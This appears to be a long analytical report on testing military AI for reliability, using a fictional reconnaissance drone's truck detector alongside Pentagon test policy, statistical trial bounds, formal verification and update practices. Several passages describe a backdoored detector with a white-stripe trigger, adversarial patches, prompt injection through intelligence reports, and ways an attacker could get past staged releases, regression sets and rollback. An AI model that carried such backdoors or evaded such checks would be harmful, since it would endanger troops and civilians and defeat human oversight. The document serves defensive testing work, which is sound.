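Suppose a detector fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the detector would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000.

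The tester finds the bound for any number of trials by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Showing that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If one trial fails, the tester has to use the probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. With p at 1 in 1,000, this probability falls to 0.05 at about 4,700 trials.

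Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe an operational test for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software's failure probability had to be below 1 in 1,000. Showing this at 99% confidence took 4,603 trials without a failure, or 6,636 with one. However, a regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after a failure the developer would have to repair the software and test it again.

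Repeating the same test until a system passes is too lenient, because a bad system will eventually pass by luck. A detector with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test, and after 14 attempts it would probably have passed at least once. Littlewood and Wright make the length of the second test depend on how long the system ran before failing the first. If the reactor software fails on trial 1,000, it needs 5,635 more failure-free trials after the repair. If it fails on trial 4,602, it needs only 2,033, because the longer run without failure is evidence of reliability.

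They also warn against treating 99% confidence as near certainty. The test gives no information about how bad the software is in the remaining 1% of cases, where it could fail every time.

Trials also have to be independent. Littlewood and Wright consider this a reasonable assumption for reactor shutdowns because these are far apart in time. For the drone, each trial has to be a separate flight, so 3,000 trials at 20 flights a day would take 150 days.

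The Pentagon usually accepts less confidence. *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014), a guide for military testers, gives 80% as the department's standard level. In its fictional example, a drone must average at least 100 hours between failures. Under a popular rule, testers fly it for 300 hours and pass it if it fails at most once. A drone that averages exactly 100 hours has a 20% chance of passing.

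However, a drone that averages 200 hours between failures still fails this test 44% of the time. Kensler recommends flying for 908 hours and allowing six failures. This keeps the confidence at 80%, and the 200-hour drone passes about 83% of the time. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British manual, notes that a test that carried no risk of a wrong verdict would have to be infinitely long.

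Testers sometimes cannot have the whole system for as long as they need. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) derives a bound for a large system's software from failure-free tests of its components. This could help with a targeting platform that a headquarters cannot spare for months of trials.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

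For civil airliners, the most often quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

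Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They showed that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for a certain time without failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

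Knowing that the developer has always produced good software helps, but not enough. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its projects, the same reasoning gives it an expected 92% chance of succeeding in the eleventh. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high when the requirement is one in a billion.

Armies may not need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need advanced technology to protect against the enemy, even though simpler designs would protect better against faults. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may well be good enough for a small reconnaissance drone, and an army can carry out the 3,000 test flights needed to demonstrate it.

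The difficulty arises again when software makes many decisions. Suppose a targeting model classifies a million friendly vehicles a year, and the army will tolerate ten being labeled as hostile. That is an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that the model meets it takes about 300,000 trials without an error.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk therefore also needed separate protection. An army could treat a targeting model the same way and add a check that does not depend on the model, such as a transponder on every friendly vehicle.

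### When the enemy chooses the input

Suppose the example drone's detector has the white-stripe backdoor, and that one ordinary truck in a million has such a stripe on its bonnet. The army flies 3,000 trials that faithfully represent normal use. The chance that any trial includes a striped truck is 0.3%. The detector finds every truck, and the testers report with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

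Their statistics are correct. But the drone misses every truck with painted stripes, so if the enemy paints stripes on a tenth of its trucks, the drone misses at least 10% of all the trucks, a hundred times the reported limit. If the enemy paints every truck, the drone misses them all. The miss rate rises because the enemy has chosen a different operational profile from the one in the trials, even though the detector is the same. More trials of the same kind would hardly help, since it would take about 3 million for a 95% chance of including even one striped truck.

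Dong and colleagues' formula shows why. An enemy who can produce a single input that the detector gets wrong can make that input as common as they like, and λ then rises towards 1, however rare the input was before the war. The same applies to printed patches and any other attack that works every time.

Statistical testing is still useful once the tester has picked an attack. If a red team flies 59 independent trials with a particular patch in varied weather and the drone finds the truck every time, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the patch fools the drone on fewer than 5% of such flights. The team cannot calculate a bound for patches in general, because it cannot draw a random sample from all the patches an enemy might design.

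If an intelligence service estimated how likely the enemy is to use each attack, testers could calculate an overall failure rate. This rate may help an army decide which attacks to test first. But the estimates can become wrong as soon as the army acts on them, because the enemy will switch to an attack that works when another stops working.

According to the National Academies, a January 2023 Pentagon directive calls for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", to provide confidence that the probability of failure is as low as possible. Testers could honestly meet this requirement by reporting a separate failure probability for each attack they tried, but a single figure for all enemy action would have no sound basis.

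### Reliability growth and retraining

Developers repair software as they test it, so they need to estimate the reliability of a program that keeps changing. A reliability growth model does this by fitting a curve to the times between successive failures. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing time, the model predicted an average of 289 units until the next failure. After 130 failures the prediction had risen to 1,054 units, but total testing time had reached 74,364 units.

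The testers had therefore spent 22 times the predicted interval at the earlier stage and 70 times at the later one. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and the ones that remain are harder to find. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extended such a curve to the reliability required of airliners. In their example, the program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

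These models assume that a repair removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in ordinary software, a bad repair can make the program worse by an unlimited amount. Retraining is a less precise kind of repair, because it can change weights throughout the network. A manufacturer that retrains the example drone's detector to find trucks among birches may make it worse at finding them on desert tracks.

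The manufacturer retrains the drone's detector every few months. The old version's failures are little evidence of how the new one will perform, so strictly the army would have to start the 3,000 trials again after each retraining. A new version could arrive before the army had finished testing the last.

Testers can instead run the new version on recordings of earlier trial flights, which takes hours rather than months. This shows whether the detector has become worse in familiar scenes. It works only if the manufacturer has kept those recordings out of the training data, since a detector may do well on images it was trained on. Like any accuracy test, it can also miss a new backdoor.

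### Common-cause failure

Engineers often make a system more reliable by duplicating its parts. Suppose the example drone processes the pictures from its two cameras in separate channels and draws a box if either channel finds a truck. If each channel misses 1% of trucks and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same truck 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as thick smoke. Both channels then miss 0.1% of trucks for that reason. The remaining 0.9% in each channel coincide by chance for 0.008% of trucks (0.9% × 0.9%), so the pair misses about 0.11% in total. That is about eleven times the rate the simple calculation gives. Eliminating all the other misses would only reduce the rate to 0.1%.

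In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent units at once. Such failures also occur when separate teams write the programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

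It is also very hard to show that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for a hundred years and probably never see two fail at once. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk of a joint failure by a factor of several hundred.

Fleets of drones make this worse, because every aircraft may run the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 drones fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail each day, and rarely more than 20. If the failures all have the same cause, the whole fleet fails on one day in 100 and no drones fail on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures a day, but a commander can plan around only the first.

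An enemy can also choose which day that is. Sending a second drone to check a road helps if the first might have a dirty lens, but it adds almost nothing against a striped truck if both drones have the same backdoor. Fitting some drones with a different model would help, provided it was not built from the same base model or trained on images that the same subcontractor labelled.

### Finding failures on paper

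The calculations above require a list of things that can go wrong. Engineers produce it through failure-mode analysis, recording for each part of the system how it could fail, what effect this would have, and whether anyone would notice. On the example drone, condensation on the thermal camera's lens would leave the detector with one working camera, and nobody would notice unless the software checked the picture's contrast. The method is good at finding single weak points but can overlook combinations of failures.

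A fault tree deals with combinations of failures by working back from an unwanted event to its causes. For example, a unit receives no report of a truck that is there if both camera channels miss the truck or if the radio fails. With a 0.11% chance that both channels miss it and a 2% chance that the radio fails, the total is about 2.1%, so the army would gain much more from a better radio than from a better detector.

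Against an enemy, these probabilities have the same problem as the trials, but the tree's structure is still useful. It shows the smallest sets of events an attacker would have to bring about: jamming the radio, or hiding the truck from both cameras. If both channels load their models from the same depot laptop, the laptop belongs in the tree as another way to cause the event, but engineers who drew the channels as independent could miss it.

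Dong and colleagues use fault trees to decide how reliable a classifier has to be. Specialists first find hazards by applying guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each function of the vehicle, a method called HAZOP. They arrange these hazards in a tree and work back from the risk that the army or company will accept for the whole vehicle to a limit for the classifier. The researchers tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They found no generally accepted way to set the limit for the whole vehicle, but suggested human performance as a benchmark.

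System-theoretic analysis starts from the losses that people want to prevent rather than from parts that might break. Analysts draw the system as control loops that show who or what gives each command and what feedback it is based on. They then ask what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, too early, too late, or in force for too long. In the security version, they also ask how an adversary could cause these errors.

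For example, an operator might tell a convoy to proceed because the drone shows an empty road, when the picture is 40 seconds old. The camera, the detector and the radio may all be working within their specifications, so a list of component failures would not include this event. An enemy who can delay the video can cause it on purpose. A clock on the operator's screen might be enough to prevent it. The method covers people and procedures that a fault tree tends to leave out, but it gives no probabilities and depends on the analysts thinking of the right scenario.

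### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of samples. A typical proof about a classifier f starts from one image x with the correct label y and shows that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε.

If the proof succeeds, no change within that limit can alter the label, no matter who chose the change. Within its limits, a proof is therefore much better evidence of robustness against an enemy than clean trials. If the proof fails, the software may find a change that fools the classifier, which the developer can then study.

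In 2021, Dong and colleagues identified size as the main limitation of methods that use logical solvers, which become impractical as the network and the number of inputs grow. Tools have improved since, so the limits they described may no longer apply. But no armed force appears to have published a proof of this kind for a complete detector in service.

Each proof would also still cover very little, even with faster tools. A proof for one picture of a truck does not apply to a picture from another angle. If ε is 1% of the brightness range, the proof does not cover a white stripe, which changes some pixels by far more. Researchers can instead try to prove that no pattern inside a given rectangle changes the label, but they then have to cover every position and size that the enemy might use.

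Proving that a classifier's answer is stable also does not prove that the answer is right. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which is perfectly stable but useless. Similarly, the backdoored detector might pass every stability proof around pictures of ordinary trucks. A stability proof around a picture of a striped truck would only confirm that the detector misses the truck every time.

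Dong and colleagues prefer to estimate the proportion of images close to a given one that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk and that a guarantee of no errors is rarely achievable. They combine these local estimates with the operational profile to obtain an overall failure probability. This is a sensible way to assess accidental failures, but it gives less assurance against an attacker who can compute the one bad image in a billion and use it.

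Littlewood and Strigini object more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. A proof about the example drone's full-precision weights, for instance, would not cover the rounded version on its processor. The manufacturer would also need new proofs after each retraining.

Proofs may be more useful for the conventional software around the model, where engineers can specify exactly what it should do. Littlewood and Strigini mention proving that a system produces a certain output only if two modules agree. For the example drone, engineers might prove that the onboard computer never loads a detector without the manufacturer's valid digital signature. That would stop an intruder at the depot from installing a different detector. Like a fingerprint check, though, it would not stop a detector that was poisoned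 before the manufacturer signed it.

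## Reliability practice when systems are classified or change quickly

An army that has flown the example drone through 3,000 trials without a failure can rely on the result only if units then fly the same version and report the trucks it misses. Reliability engineers need failure reports, a fixed configuration, access for testers, and time to retest after each change. Secrecy and speed both interfere with this work. Old software tends to stay on secret networks too long, while a fast programme may replace a model before anyone has finished testing it.

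### Failure reports from an isolated network

The Pentagon keeps its secret and top-secret networks separate from the internet, so files must enter through controlled transfer points or on media that staff have scanned. An outsider with a stolen password cannot log in from the internet, and malicious code that does get in has no easy way to send documents out. This separation protects a system like Maven well against remote intruders, but less well against threats that arrive in approved material. A poisoned model still contains its backdoor after the transfer, and an intelligence report that quotes a web page can carry a prompt injection.

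Isolation also hides failures from the developer. If a commercial model starts giving bad answers, the developer can read users' complaints and often the conversations too. On a classified network, someone has to notice the error, write it up, and get permission to release a report with the secret details removed. If the report is reduced to "wrong answer to a question about ships", the developer can't reproduce the failure. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the prompts that military users give Claude.

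How much a developer learns depends on where the model runs. According to Defense One (2026), "access" for the National Security Agency (NSA) could mean using a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving the model for security testing. A company that runs the service can log errors itself, but when the government runs a copy, the company relies on what officials tell it.

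Unreported failures make a system look better than it is. Suppose crews notice one in five of the trucks that the example drone misses, and report half of those. The manufacturer hears about 10% of the misses, so a detector that misses 5% of trucks appears to miss 0.5%. If the next version misses 10% of trucks but busier crews report only a quarter of the misses they notice, the manufacturer still sees a miss rate of 0.5%.

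The joint task force of US Cyber Command and the NSA faces this problem in assessing how commercial AI models can run safely on top-secret networks. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both organisations, announced the task force in an internal email, according to The Decoder, which cites a Politico report. A Cyber Command officer runs it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. The immediate reason for creating it was the arrival of models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers.

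*Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 that let AI systems from more suppliers, including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX, onto its classified networks. Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Sabin (2026), for *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command intends to test and deploy the strongest models regardless of which country they come from. If a model from a rival country failed on a top-secret network, the command could hardly report the failure to the developer.

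MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could process such data but could not be trained on it. The Decoder's summary adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that company staff would need clearances to see it, and that a trial with unclassified data would come first.

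Such training could make a model more reliable, because its training data would look more like the reports that analysts give it. An enemy would also learn less about the military version by studying the public one. But the Pentagon would probably have to classify the trained model at the same level as its training data, because models can repeat passages they have learned. Fewer engineers could then examine it. Faults that the public finds in the commercial version might also be absent from the military one, which might have faults that the commercial version lacks.

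### Old software and new models

A configuration is easy to keep fixed on an isolated network, since nothing changes until somebody brings in an update. But known flaws also remain until then. A vendor that publishes a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any unpatched system.

*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports a September speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence and directs its IT agency. He said the department had put off network maintenance for three decades, and he ruled out any further delay to patches and upgrades. He thinks AI has made delay more dangerous because attackers can now chain together flaws that each seem insignificant. He also said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws with no patch yet, had risen tenfold.

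Stanton blamed the backlog on a habit of treating networks differently from tanks and ships, whose upkeep nobody would neglect for so long. He did not blame isolation, so his account shows that patches arrive late across Pentagon networks, but not how much later they arrive on the isolated ones.

Stanton was just as firmly against making changes that nobody understands. He said an infantryman's radio may depend on a network circuit, and an AI agent that altered a setting could cut him off during a firefight. He suggested using a digital twin, a software copy of the network, to predict the effects of a change before making it. The twin would have to be updated along with the network, because a copy of last year's settings can't predict what a patch will do to this year's.

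There is pressure to change AI models quickly. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for buying models. The text requires only that the department be able to deploy models that quickly, although GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes it as a mandate to do so. The requirement concerns frontier models from commercial vendors, so it would not cover the example drone's detector.

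The rest of Hegseth's memo pushes for speed, though. He writes that the department cannot work with models that are months old, and he lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with authorizations to operate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law. The AI office has to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Measures of mission effects could include failures, but the memo does not require anyone to count them.

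Approval takes much longer than the 30-day schedule allows. Courtney (2026), a Navy lieutenant, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that authorization typically takes three to six months or longer. Courtney adds that an Army system approved for the office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field. A model that took six months to approve would enter service five months behind schedule.

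President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but also for rigorous testing. It directs agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, any system that troops depend on. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until about October, to submit standard test methods. The memorandum also counts both malfunctions and attacks as AI incidents, which is sensible because a unit can then report a failure before anyone knows its cause.

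### Fewer testers with access

Testing a classified AI system takes people who understand machine learning, hold the right clearance and have a need to know about that programme. Suppose 200 engineers in a country can compute an attack on a detector. If half of them have a clearance and a tenth of those have access to the programme, ten are left. The Pentagon can't easily find more testers among its own staff. *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said the department's cyber workforce was 24,000 people short, out of about 240,000. The official did not say how many of the vacancies were for testers.

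The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of major weapons, lost most of its staff in 2025. An order Hegseth issued that May cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to GAO findings that Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes in a letter to him. The test office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173, though GAO attributes that reduction to several factors.

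Some of the posts have been restored. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The cyber assessment team had nine, one fewer than before the order, but the land warfare team had only five, down from 19. An assessment of an AI-guided ground vehicle would presumably need both teams.

The letter from Senator Warren's office also describes how the cuts affected the work. Staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. For about two months they had no access to the central store of test data, because Hegseth had ended the support contract with the non-profit institute that managed it. They also lost some access to the secure rooms where people handle classified material, and without such a room even a tester with the right clearance can't read the results of a classified trial.

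Fast-track programmes get the least attention. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on a purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO raised the concern that the armed services might be using that route to avoid operational tests. It concluded that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, though this does not show that any have.

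The office has also become more secretive. On 30 July 2026, it took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a military identity card to see them (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses.

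The explanation is plausible for future reports, since individually harmless records can reveal secrets when combined. It is weaker for old reports, which any foreign intelligence service has had years to copy. But an engineer at a small drone firm who did not save copies can no longer look up how earlier systems failed.

### The case for speed

Those who want faster fielding argue that a system in a test laboratory protects nobody. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber units, says that AI agents have cut the time needed to prepare a cyberattack from months or years to minutes and seconds, so defences have to arrive as fast. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race and holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also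 treats use as a kind of test, in which operators try a system and send feedback "within days not years".

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", which implies that slow approval is itself a danger. Hegseth considered much of the test office's work redundant, and a spokesman told Bertrand (2025), for *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, that the cuts to the office would remove duplication.

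Officials in the office replied, through Bertrand, that they were the only independent auditor of equipment across all the services and had no power to stop a programme. CBS News reports that no weapon can legally enter full production without the office's signoff. Both statements can be true if the law requires the office to give a verdict before full production but doesn't require that verdict to be favourable. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials accepted that the cuts might get weapons to troops sooner but feared the loss of independent oversight.

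The testers' best argument, which concerns GAO's word "undocumented", is that troops can often work around a weakness they know about. For example, a unit that knows its drone's detector fails in fog can send a scout. Finding that failure before the drone enters service need not delay its fielding.

Testers can also work quickly. In December 2025, GAO recommended that programmes involve testers from the start, test in short rounds, use digital twins and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

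Both sides' arguments have drawbacks, which the example drone can illustrate. Suppose a unit looks for ten hidden trucks a day. Crews watching plain video miss 15% of them, and crews with the new detector miss 5%, so without the detector the unit misses one more truck a day on average. If the army waits 150 days for the 3,000 trials, the unit misses about 150 trucks that it would have found with the detector.

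Suppose the army fields the detector at once and gains a truck a day, but after 70 days the enemy finds a pattern that makes the detector miss half the trucks. Crews who trust the detector then find 3.5 fewer trucks a day than they would have found on their own, so 20 days of losses cancel the 70 trucks gained. Over the same 150 days, the army still finds more trucks by fielding early than by waiting if somebody notices the problem within those 20 days and the crews go back to plain video. If it takes longer, the army would have done better to wait. Even this comparison favors waiting for the trials, because it assumes that they would have revealed the weakness.

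The disagreement is therefore more about whether people will notice failures in use, report them, and be able to undo them than about how much testing is enough. People can notice, report, and correct a memo that a language model has garbled, so the department can reasonably offer the model to everyone and fix it later. If a detector wrongly shows an empty road, the crew will not notice the failure and has no reason to report it. If a targeting model labels a bus as a missile launcher, people may notice very soon after the strike, but nobody can reverse it. Hegseth's argument that use reveals faults is convincing for the language model but weak for the detector and the targeting model.

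### Retesting every month

If the example drone's manufacturer issued a new detector every month, the army would have to fly 36,000 trials a year to keep showing that each version misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 trucks. One test unit flies 20 trials a day, so the army would need five units, and they would finish testing each version only on the day the next one arrived. The table shows what one unit could do instead if the drone found the truck on every flight.

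| Days of testing | Flights | What the trials show, with 95% confidence | Days of use before the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 140 | Misses fewer than 2.1% | 23 |
| 15 | 300 | Misses fewer than 1% | 15 |
| 30 | 600 | Misses fewer than 0.5% | 0 |
| 150 | 3,000 | Misses fewer than 0.1% | None; five newer versions are out |

A week of flying would provide enough evidence for a drone whose crews can tolerate a 2% miss rate, but an army that needs a 0.1% miss rate has to update the drone less often or find another source of evidence.

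Judging a language model's answers takes longer than generating them. A computer can run 3,000 prompts in hours, but if an analyst needs ten minutes to check each resulting summary against its sources, the checking takes 500 hours. With monthly releases, that would occupy about three people full time. A second model could do the checking faster, though it might share the first one's weaknesses.

Courtney proposes to save effort by matching the level of testing to the risk. Chatbots and document summaries would go through an automated check within 72 hours, aids for intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review, and weapons and targeting software would need the full process. The services would also have to consider each other's test results, which currently have no formal standing. Even if the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy still tests it from the beginning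 before using it on ship turbines.

The tiers make sense for software with one purpose, but a general language model is harder to assign to a tier because the same user can ask it to summarise a travel policy and then intercepted messages. The department would have to limit what each approved version may read, or test the model for its riskiest likely use.

Courtney also warns that the Pentagon keeps its AI security rules separate from its operational tests, so a model could pass the tests and still be easy to attack. He wants to require attacks in every model's evaluation, which would add to the monthly workload.

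### Safer updates and what they miss

Software companies reduce the need for full retests by limiting the damage a bad update can do. Their methods also suit military AI, but an attacker can get past each one.

| Method | What it catches | An attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: a few drones get the new version first | Faults that show up within a few flights | A backdoor whose trigger the enemy holds back until the whole fleet has the new version |
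| Regression set: engineers run every version on the same recordings | Trucks that the old version found and the new one misses | A trigger or pattern that appears in none of the recordings |
| Rollback: units reinstall the previous version | Faults that came with the latest update | A backdoor in the public base model, which earlier versions share |
| Fallback mode: crews switch off the detector and watch the video | Failures that somebody notices | A pattern that makes the detector show an empty road |

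A staged release depends on good reporting. Suppose ten drones run a new version with a fault that affects 1% of flights, and each drone flies twice a day for a week. The fault has about a 75% chance of occurring at least once in those 140 flights. If crews notice only one in five such failures, the chance that anyone sees it falls to about 24%. The manufacturer could improve those odds by having someone review all the video from the ten drones, which would be impossible for the whole fleet.

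Engineers can add each new enemy pattern to the regression set so that later versions are tested on it too. But they need video from the unit that found the pattern, and on a classified programme it may not reach them. They also have to keep the set secret from anyone who could tamper with the model, because an attacker with access to the set can check that a poisoned version passes before delivering it.

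Rollback takes time when technicians have to connect each drone to a laptop. A depot that handles 50 drones a day would need 20 days for a fleet of 1,000. Rollback also creates a route for attack, because the manufacturer's signature on an old version is still valid. An intruder at the depot could reinstall a detector with a weakness the enemy already knows how to exploit. To prevent this, the army has to keep a list of the versions it still trusts and make the drones check it.

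An enemy can also exploit a fallback mode. If crews switch off the detector whenever it behaves oddly, an enemy can get it switched off by making it behave oddly, without having to fool it. If the enemy then jams the video link, the crew loses the video as well as the detection boxes. Crews also need practice working without the detector, and enough people to watch every video.

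## What a formal vulnerability assessment would involve

Before an army can retest a system after each update, it needs a first assessment to repeat. For conventional software, the Pentagon has a settled procedure. The Department of Defense (2020) divides cybersecurity testing into six phases:

1. Understand the requirements: what the system has to protect, and against whom.
2. Characterise the attack surface.
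3. Cooperative vulnerability identification: testers look for weaknesses with the developer's help.
4. Adversarial developmental testing: testers attack as an enemy would, while engineers can still change the design.
5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment: testers look for weaknesses again, and try to exploit them, in the system that units will receive.
6. Adversarial assessment: a red team attacks while ordinary users and network defenders do their jobs.

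Each cooperative phase comes before an adversarial one because it finds the easy faults with little effort. A red team that spends its week getting in through a default password learns little about the harder weaknesses behind it.

In March 2025, Bastian showed DARPA's bidders how these phases compared with what the Pentagon had for AI. The first three existed only in a weaker form, in which staff "conceptualized" security requirements and attack surfaces and looked for vulnerabilities in isolation. The last three had no AI equivalent.

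Three months earlier, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, had already required survivability tests to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction attacks. This is consistent with Bastian's slide, because an official can require a test before anyone has the tools to do it well. The example drone's programme manager could be required to test the detector against poisoned data with no accepted method for doing so.

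### Approval for the system, evidence for the model

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) fits AI into the existing approval process by dividing a system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer, meaning the computers and software that host the model, needs an authorization to operate, but the model does not. Instead, a team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure's file: where the model came from, how the developer trained it, a software bill of materials, and the results of scans and tests. The authorizing official then judges the whole file.

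Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization unless the authorizing official decides that the risk has changed. This would explain how Transportation Command's engineers could add applications to Maven so quickly. The rule saves time, but it depends on someone noticing when a new model changes the risk.

The guide also covers matters that an ordinary security review might miss. Before a system enters service, teams should decide what would make them retrain its model. They should also retest the model after fixing a flaw in the infrastructure, in case the fix affected it. Monitoring should look for junk data meant to sway the model's outputs, and for queries meant to make monitoring too expensive. If a team cannot fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official must either refuse authorization or record why the system may run anyway.

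Most of the guide is advice. Pentagon organisations may adapt it, each sets its own risk tolerance, and none has to apply it to systems already in operation. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, though they should take performance into account. An official could therefore follow the guide and authorise a well-protected drone whose detector fails against a printed sheet. The Department of Defense also concedes that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

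### Testing for bad behaviour as well as break-ins

A conventional penetration tester succeeds by gaining access to something such as an account, database or server. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a wider standard, under which an attacker penetrates a system by making its AI behave in a way that violates an operational objective. A truck crew that fools a drone's AI with a printed patch could meet this standard without breaking into the drone's computers. Break-ins still count as one way of causing the behaviour. The tester has to state a threat model and show that the attacker could feasibly cause the behaviour.

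The tester starts from the system's purpose and works backwards. The six steps are to define the objectives, work out which of the model's behaviours affect those objectives, find where an attacker could influence those behaviours, decide what counts as failure, run attack scenarios, and report the evidence. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the report should give the number of trials and the success rate. The table shows how the five possible outcomes apply to the example drone.

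| Outcome | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A patch repeatedly hides trucks from the crew |
| Conditional penetration | The patch works only when the crew watches the boxes and ignores the video |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The patch lowers the detector's score, but the drone still reports the truck |
| Non-security model failure | The detector misses a truck in fog, with no enemy involved |
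| No observed penetration | None of the attacks in the test works |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their workflow with an assistant that sorts security alerts. They define terms and describe a procedure, but offer no evidence that teams who use it find more weaknesses. The most useful part for a military tester is the requirement to set objectives that a system can clearly fail. "The drone should be reliable" is too vague, but a tester can check "the crew must report a truck on the road before the convoy reaches it." A specific objective can be too narrow, though. This one would not cover a detector that labels a bus as a military truck.

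### The example drone from start to finish

Suppose the army wants the example drone to check roads ahead of supply convoys. The assessment below combines the Pentagon's phases with tests of behaviour. All its results are fictional.

| Step | Inputs | Who does it | Output | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission losses | Convoy orders, reports of past ambushes | Convoy commander and programme office | A list of losses, each with a limit | A tester could tell from a recording whether each loss had occurred |
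| Inventory | Component table, contracts, bill of materials | Programme office and suppliers | An inventory with unknowns marked | Each entry has evidence, or still says "unknown" after a written request |
| Attack paths | Inventory, intelligence on the enemy, known flaws | Cyber and AI testers together | A ranked list | Two outside reviewers can add no path that would rank near the top |
| Tests with full access | Model weights, training images, build server | Government engineers and the manufacturer | Fixes, and a list of attacks that still work | The team has fixed and retested each path, sent it to the field test, or recorded what remains open |
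| Adversarial field test | Working attacks, a test range, ordinary crews | Independent red team | Misses with and without each attack | The team has flown the number of flights it planned |
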